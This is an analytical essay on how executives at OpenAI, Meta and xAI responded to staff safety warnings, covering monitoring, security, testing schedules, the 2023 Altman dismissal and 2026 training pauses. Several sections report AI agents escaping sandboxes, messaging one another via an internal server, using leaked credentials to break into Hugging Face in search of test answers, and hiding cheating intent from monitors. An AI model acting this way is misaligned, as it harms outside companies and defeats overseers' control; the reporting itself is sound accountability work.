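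The employees had pointed to a missing safeguard, but the Times does not report that they predicted a model would escape its test environment, or sandbox, and attack another company. Sandboxes are meant to keep a model away from real systems, while monitoring lets staff or software watch what the model does. Better monitoring could have alerted someone to stop the run, if the monitor detected the behaviour and a person reacted in time, but it would not have closed the gap through which the models got out.

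OpenAI later adopted something close to what the two employees wanted. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors frontier models in most settings, including all internal deployments where they use tools. This is good evidence that the employees had identified a real weakness. So is a retrospective review in which OpenAI found unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

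Monitoring might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI wrote in its post that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. In September, a newer model got through strengthened safeguards and reached the internet. Still, monitoring in July would probably have given OpenAI a chance to cut the attack short, which would have been a large benefit to the companies under attack.

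### Security warnings since before ChatGPT

In early November 2026, Reuters cited five people who said that OpenAI staff had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic, according to the story, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

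They feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain details of OpenAI's technology fairly easily. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see how many projects outside their own job worked. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on the messaging service Slack. The repository was so confusing that it may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material, so the risk is greater than it was in 2022, when executives might have tolerated it.

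OpenAI disputed part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work was kept in separate repositories with strict controls and that the shared repository did not contain model weights. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said the company invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

Three later events bear on the warnings, and they match them to different degrees:

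- In early 2023, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from internal discussions, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reported. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also supports the complaint that too much information was open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about foreign espionage came after this breach, so it doesn't count as a prediction of it.
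- In July 2026, Hacktron's researchers used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. This is very close to what staff had feared. Stricter internal access might not have kept the researchers out, but it would have reduced what they could see.
- In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. Tighter access to documents might have hindered the searches, but it would have done nothing about a recorder in a meeting room.

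Three people also told Reuters about a weakness in the sandboxes. They said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, and that employees often modified them without always having the changes checked. The danger they described was that outsiders could break in, rather than that models could get out, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. A review might have found the hole the models used, or it might have missed it because the reviewers were looking for human attackers. Reuters doesn't say that anyone had taken this problem to executives. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly.

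OpenAI has since begun to change its approach. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of an effort to secure its internal systems. One person told Reuters that Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another "internal security sprint" and raised its rewards for exceptional findings to as much as $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

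Staff had wanted better security for years, but the engineers moved within weeks of the July attack, so the attack is the likelier trigger. The earlier complaints may still have helped by telling Sottiaux where the weaknesses were. Leadership also had reasons to hesitate before the attack, because every restriction on access slows down researchers who need the code, and an open culture helps a company recruit them. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

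### A week for GPT-4o, days for o3

Complaints about testing time are easier to check, since the launch and the testing period have dates. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluation of GPT-4o into one week despite complaints from employees. The evaluation was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Leadership had set a May launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the pressure. Fortune reported nine days instead of a week, perhaps because its sources counted from a different starting point.

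A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the week had been "squeezed" but was long enough to complete the tests. In April he had discussed the tight schedule with leaders including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and they had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked. His team rehearsed and had human evaluators standing by in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to study the results.

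The fallback plan was a real concession by leadership because it let a bad test result change which model the public received, although the launch date stayed the same. The plan could only help if a week was long enough for the tests to reveal a problem. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that the company treated the tests as an afterthought, and a pass would not change that.

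Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process" and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said the company would set aside more time in future. The preparedness representative said his team had agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine its most powerful models. GPT-4's testers had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One person testing the then unreleased o3 called the new approach "a recipe for disaster" (TechBriefly, 2025). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

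The best argument for a longer testing period came from the people who had tested GPT-4, who said they discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. A week-long test would have missed them, unless later tests had become much more efficient. Andrew White, a chemist on the outside team, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and, with added software, to find somewhere to make it (Financial Times, 2023). OpenAI was able to act on such findings before it released the model more widely.

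Comparing six months with a few days is still unfair in some respects. Outside experts had probed GPT-4 by hand, while by 2025 OpenAI had automated tests and experience with earlier models. A modest update may also need less study than a large advance. OpenAI also describes a longer review, lasting several weeks, in which outside assessors examined its methods for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. But the complaint about short testing times doesn't come only from anonymous testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said publicly that it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than with o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

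If the testers' accounts are right, OpenAI probably did not keep Held's promise of more time in the case of o3. Some doubt remains because she was talking about the Preparedness process, and the Financial Times' figures may include other testing. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that ran that process and divided the team's subjects among senior staff in separate teams, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

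None of these accounts connects GPT-4o or o3 to the kind of catastrophe that staff were testing for. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, and one complaint attributes a teenager's death to a decision to "curtail safety testing" (Gulf News' *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*). Even if the courts accept that claim, the staff who complained about GPT-4o's schedule had not predicted this kind of harm. Another month of Preparedness tests would probably not have revealed how the chatbot treated vulnerable users.

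### More specific warnings at OpenAI, Meta and xAI

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but others doubted that the case met the standard for that, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Leadership decided not to contact the authorities, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

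OpenAI's rule was to contact police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and the company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning (The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*). Survivors suing the company allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the global affairs team's head was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played a part (WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

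The employees who wanted to call the police had identified the right person and the right kind of danger eight months before the attack. It is much less certain that a call would have prevented it. Local police already knew Van Rootselaar from visits over her mental health and had once temporarily removed firearms from the home. A report about the chats might have led them to do more, or they might have judged the evidence the same way OpenAI's leaders did.

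The evidence about Meta comes from internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit over harm to children. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, objected to chatbots that would let adults have romantic conversations with characters presented as minors. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block these chatbots. According to a February 2024 message described in Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also wanted to block them, and to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers.

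Staff had less success with another request. In March, an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The published documents include nothing written by Zuckerberg himself, and Meta's spokesman accused the state of cherry-picking. Discovery in a lawsuit can reveal messages that no employee would leak, but the side that publishes them chooses which ones the public sees first.

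Meta's staff had warned of sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, the harm alleged in the lawsuit. Parental controls would have protected only the children whose parents used them, but they were a specific measure against this danger. The messages suggest that leadership considered the controls and rejected them.

Safety teams at X, Elon Musk's social media company, also repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to a Washington Post report that ran in The Nightly as *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Users later produced sexualised images of real people with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had only two or three people, according to heise online's *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated*, and KEYT reported that several staff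 left in the weeks before the scandal. These accounts don't specify the exact safeguard the teams requested. A block on sexualised edits of photographs would have addressed the problem directly, though some users would have looked for ways around it.

Less evidence is available about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Times reports that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic have also escaped test environments and attacked other systems, but it doesn't describe earlier warnings from staff at those companies. Both the Times and Reuters were investigating OpenAI, so we can infer little from their coverage about whether anyone at the other companies had raised an alarm. OpenAI's staff may have more to complain about, or they may talk to reporters more.

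### The problem of hindsight

All these warnings look more persuasive now than they did when executives received them. Reporters have much more reason to search for old emails after an attack than to write about a warning of harm that never happened.

Suppose staff at a company send executives 100 warnings in a year, and five come true. Reporters learn of four of those five, but only five of the other 95. The public then sees nine warnings, of which four, or 44%, came true. The executives had to respond to all 100 without knowing which 5% would come true.

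Warnings can be worth acting on even if few of them come true. For example, an incident might cost a company $100 million, and a $1 million safeguard might halve its chance of happening. If the warning has a 5% chance of coming true, the safeguard prevents $2.5 million in losses on average, so the executive should approve it even though it will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. If the safeguard would cost $10 million in delays, the same calculation favours refusal, at least if the company counts only its own losses.

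Successful warnings are also hard to recognise afterwards. OpenAI acted on the chemical weapons finding before GPT-4's wide release, but nobody knows whether this prevented an attack or whether none would have happened anyway. If leadership had granted the request for better monitoring and staff had stopped the models early in July, the episode might have looked like a minor fault in a test.

Hindsight bias also distorts memories of warnings, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Several former employees told Reuters that the recording device at OpenAI had not surprised them, but they said so after its discovery. The emails about monitoring are free of this bias, unlike the recollections of complaints made before ChatGPT. Hindsight can make it easy to forget the reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case who doubted that the messages justified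 calling the police.

The executives should be judged on what they knew when they replied. In the monitoring case, they knew that two employees saw a gap in the oversight of the company's newest models, and they gave the release schedule as their reason for going ahead. The Times doesn't report how much the extra monitoring would have cost or how long it would have delayed a release. If the delay would have been a few days, the refusal was hard to defend even before the attack, but a delay of months would have made the choice harder, though the executives could still have limited what the models were allowed to do in the meantime.

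## Concerns taken to the board: OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, after two of his most senior colleagues gave directors evidence that he misled people. By 22 November he had his job back, and three of the four directors who removed him had lost their seats. Most staff in the earlier cases took their concerns to executives, but this complaint was about the chief executive and went to the board, which alone could overrule him.

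Many of the details come from a lawsuit in which most of the people involved in Altman's dismissal testified under oath. Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and later left, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury in the 2026 trial had to decide Musk's claims, not whether the directors were right.

### A board with the power to dismiss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board still governed both. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal of its chief executive, it said the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" was to advance the mission of artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity. Most directors were independent and held no equity in the company, so in principle they could slow OpenAI down or dismiss its chief executive without losing money.

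The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Removing a director took four votes. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote against themselves, so the other four all had to agree.

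Three more directors had left earlier that year. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the same four votes would have been one short of a majority. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had held the formal power to remove Altman for years, but it could use that power only after a series of departures that had nothing to do with safety staff.

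### The memo and Murati's screenshots

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which records his October 2025 testimony for the lawsuit, is the most detailed first-hand account of how the case against Altman reached the board. Sutskever said he had discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions with the board "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

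Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever told the trial he had collected evidence for about a year and had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time". In his deposition, however, he said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him hadn't seemed feasible.

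Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included her written review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. One set concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal group that reviewed risky releases and was separate from the board of directors. Under a heading about "lying to Mira", Sutskever wrote that Altman had misrepresented to her what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the DSB. The dispute involved the model GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the group's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

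Sutskever had not checked the story with Kwon. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. He had thought he knew at the time, but his information was second-hand. He also repeated unverified claims from Murati about Altman's departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator and Brockman's from the payments company Stripe. He said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo.

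The allegations may still have been true. Murati, who unlike Sutskever was a first-hand witness, has since testified to much of the same conduct. But in November 2023 the directors were relying on a memo in which Sutskever passed on material that came largely from her. In it he suggested that they talk to other people, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he didn't know whether they ever did.

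### What the directors say Altman told them about safety

Toner gave her reasons publicly in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had more than once given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Rosie Campbell, the former AGI Readiness researcher, testified at the trial about one failure of those processes. According to CryptoRank, Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had evaluated it, and the episode was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Campbell accepted that the model posed no major risk, but she wanted processes "we know are being followed reliably".

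These complaints concern whether the company followed its review procedure and whether Altman told the truth about it. Nobody is on record saying that a dangerous model was released, but a director could still reasonably treat the complaints as serious. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and he didn't think Toner attended every meeting in person. Both therefore depended heavily on Altman and his staff to tell them what was happening. If a chief executive wrongly tells a board that a model has passed its review, the board has no reason to use its legal power to delay the release.

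### From the dismissal to the return

Altman learned of his removal on a video call, minutes before it took effect. In the announcement, the board said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no example. The board named Murati as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though it expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, then director of research.

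The next day, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap acknowledged in a memo that staff might be feeling "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear" (Fortune, 2023). Staff had also heard that the dismissal wasn't a response to malfeasance, which ruled out the most obvious reason for removing someone so suddenly and left them to guess at another.

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

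That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

Meanwhile, Murati was working to bring Altman back. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Apparently the directors either had not shown him the memo before hiring him or had not persuaded him with it.

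On 20 November Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The same day, almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them unless the directors stepped down. Counts range from the 738 signatories mentioned earlier to 745, though *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the number above 750. The counts probably differ because people kept signing, but all of them are more than 95% of the company.

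Sutskever signed too. He testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, and he was back in charge the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Under the deal, Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation.

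### Safety or candour

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

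WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", so a reasonable board could have either fired him or kept him. It also concluded that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took the summary of the review to mean that the directors should not have fired Altman, which goes beyond the findings.

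Toner's testimony is closer to WilmerHale's account than the two sides' public argument suggests. She said there was no single cause for the dismissal, only "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Murati said she was worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Neither described the dismissal as a response to a dangerous product.

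They differ on how much safety concerns contributed to the loss of trust. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports Toner's testimony that OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety, and that safety had a lower priority once the for-profit business existed. McCauley echoed those concerns. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes Sutskever as saying Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". For these three, a chief executive they could not believe was a safety problem even if every current product was harmless. WilmerHale's phrase "product safety" would not obviously cover that worry.

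Still, most of the memo's known contents are about management. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which Amodei made before leaving to cofound Anthropic. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, so the complaints were partly personal.

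The dismissal was mainly a dispute about candour rather than an ordinary safety request, though Altman's critics said safety reviews were among the things he had been untruthful about. There is no public evidence that Sutskever or Murati had asked Altman for a delay or more compute, been refused, and appealed to the directors. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman neglecting the risks of AI, but that is a general concern, and Sutskever's remedy was a new chief executive.

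Altman rejects most of this. At the trial he said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He called himself honest and trustworthy.

Every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the decision they were defending. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the old board to look incompetent. The new directors commissioned WilmerHale's review after Altman had already returned, and a finding that he had to leave would have been very awkward for them. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI in 2025 and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These ties make his criticism of Altman more credible, because he had little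 to gain from it.

### Why legal authority was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale later confirmed it. But most of the value of the organisation they controlled lay in its staff, who were free to leave.

Many employees owned equity, and Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Suppose an employee holds shares worth $1 million in the sale, and thinks it has a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returns but only a 30% chance if he doesn't. His return is then worth $600,000 to her on average. She might also want him back out of loyalty, or because she sincerely believes the directors wrecked a good company, or for other reasons. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support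 him. Most of those who signed the letter had never seen the allegations, and the letter doesn't indicate why each person signed, so its 745 signatures don't show that 745 people had weighed the allegations and found them weak.

OpenAI had arranged for its independent directors to own no equity so that money wouldn't sway them. This worked, but it also meant that in a crisis the directors, who had the authority, wanted different things from the people who owned shares.

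Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign believable. Seven hundred people can't easily find new jobs together in a week, and those who resign separately lose their colleagues and projects. Microsoft could employ all of them at once, in the same teams, and it already supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. It held only a minority stake and had no seat on the board, but it didn't need control of the company to hire its staff.

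This also undercut Toner's answer to the executives. A nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might sensibly close its business rather than let it do harm. But if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the same researchers would have built much the same systems for a company with shareholders, and the nonprofit would have had no say over the work.

The directors also gave only one sentence of public explanation, while staff and investors publicly supported Altman for days. Sutskever had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way". The directors may have had good reasons for saying so little. Publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati, who was running the company for them that weekend, and the details might have invited a lawsuit. They had also kept their discussions secret before the announcement, since Sutskever thought Altman would block them if he found out. As a result, nobody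 outside a small group knew why the directors had acted, and they had no allies ready to defend them.

Even Murati, who believed the complaints and had supplied the evidence, backed Altman's return because she thought the company was at risk of falling apart. By then, she and Sutskever both saw the choice as one between Altman and no company, and neither thought keeping him was worse than losing the company.

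### The case against the directors

A less sympathetic reading is that the directors failed because they handled Altman's removal badly, and that the episode reveals little about what happens when staff ask for more safety work. A lot of evidence supports this reading. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without telling key stakeholders, and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever, who voted with them, called the process "rushed", attributed this to the board's inexperience, and came away believing in "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

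OpenAI's lawyer also raised Toner's links to people around Anthropic. In October 2023 she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Sutskever had discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. These facts give Altman's defenders some reason to suspect a contest for control, though a director with a stake in the outcome can still be right about the chief executive's honesty.

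A more careful board might have interviewed Kwon and McGrew, put the allegations to Altman, briefed Microsoft, and lined up a chief executive who had seen the evidence. It would then have had something to tell staff on the first day. That could have split the signatories, and a board facing 300 resignations is in a much better position than one facing 745. But the equity and Microsoft's money would still have been factors, and a slower inquiry would have given Altman time to organise against it, so it is hard to say whether a well-run dismissal would have lasted.

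The critics are right that nobody can infer from this case how executives respond to a request for chips or three more weeks of testing. In the terms used for other cases, the board granted Sutskever's request and then reversed itself. But he had asked it to remove a popular chief executive, which threatened almost everyone at the company with a loss. If the directors had insisted that GPT-4 Turbo wait for its safety review, few people would have resigned over it.

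The episode changed who would hear the next complaint. In March 2024 the new board expressed full confidence in Altman, returned him to the board, and added three directors with experience of running large organisations. It also set up a hotline for employees and contractors. That May, the board formed a safety committee that included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). An employee could now report a concern about him anonymously, but any director who took it up would know that most of the directors who voted to remove him in November had since left the board.

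## When companies did slow down or spend more on safety

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety reasons, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. Leaders at both companies also moved staff to safety work. These decisions show that executives sometimes make such sacrifices. They are weaker evidence that safety staff can persuade executives, because a company may stop a training run after an accident without having listened to the people who warned about it.

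### Delays before the summer of 2026

AI companies have sometimes held models back before anything went wrong. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but didn't offer it to the public until March 2023. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it first used the model for safety research and began releasing it once the gap with the best public models was smaller.

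Leaders seem to have chosen both delays themselves rather than conceding to staff. Anthropic's founders already understood the risks. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first, but this was a smaller sacrifice in 2022 than it would be now, because few customers were choosing between rival chatbots before ChatGPT came out that November.

Anthropic delayed a model for longer in 2026, and probably lost more by it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei had good reason at that point to emphasise what Anthropic had sacrificed, but the delay began months before the summer's accidents, so they can't have caused it.

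### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In one test, ExploitGym, a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The models worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software from an internal OpenAI server that was online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident that followed.

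Agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, had already discovered in May that they could use that server to message one another and reach the internet. Their activity crashed it in early July. The security team rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. They shared 14 login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. From 11 July, they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for answers to the test.

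The attack did not improve their scores. Many agents already had the hidden text but believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The agents had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

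In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had observed an agent using the message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. But the leaders who handled the server crash in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Nobody is on record as having refused a request in this case; the information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical, reporting that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

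Outsiders have not fully checked that history. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore left out what staff noticed in May and how managers responded.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while continuing with smaller runs and tests. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

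The company also said on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its framework calls for a halt. This warning came from tests, since Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

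OpenAI also spent more on safety. It redirected staff to security, safety and alignment. When it moved research to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first, so those teams could resume before others. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team a similar share of compute, but for research on future models rather than for guarding current ones.

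The incident and the Astra tests probably did the most to change leaders' minds. Two employees had asked for better monitoring months earlier without getting it, and staff had seen the agents misbehaving in May. But OpenAI paused only after its models attacked another company. Hugging Face had also made the intrusion public, so OpenAI could hardly have dealt with it privately.

Staff may still have had some influence because they could quit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have quit without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. But Freedman is outside OpenAI, and Axios doesn't quote anyone at the company who gives the risk of resignations as a reason for the pause.

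The company had commercial reasons both to pause and to carry on. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it could lose customers over either a delay or a second attack.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after adding safety and security requirements for its training environment. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. By then it had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, but judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

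OpenAI had tested Astra on some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where it could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The pause explains at most part of this large improvement, since OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects. The test also resembled an incident that OpenAI's engineers had just spent weeks studying, so it is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a situation they hadn't anticipated.

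Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, welcomed the pause. She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards rather than commit to a fixed delay. This makes technical sense, because nobody knows in advance how long a repair will take. But it leaves a lot to the company's judgement, and OpenAI both wrote the requirements for restarting and decided that it had met them.

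### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

About three weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI paused training again. A research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead linked the pause to agents unexpectedly probing government websites. Both may have contributed, but OpenAI's later explanation focused on the configuration error.

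The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October. It must have begun around 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September. Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how staff had set up some services, and they escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down.

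OpenAI said the agents hadn't found an easy route to the internet that they could also hide from its monitors. That leaves open whether there were harder routes, or ones the monitors would catch. On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities. They may have told OpenAI sooner, but the restart evidently didn't depend on a published outside review.

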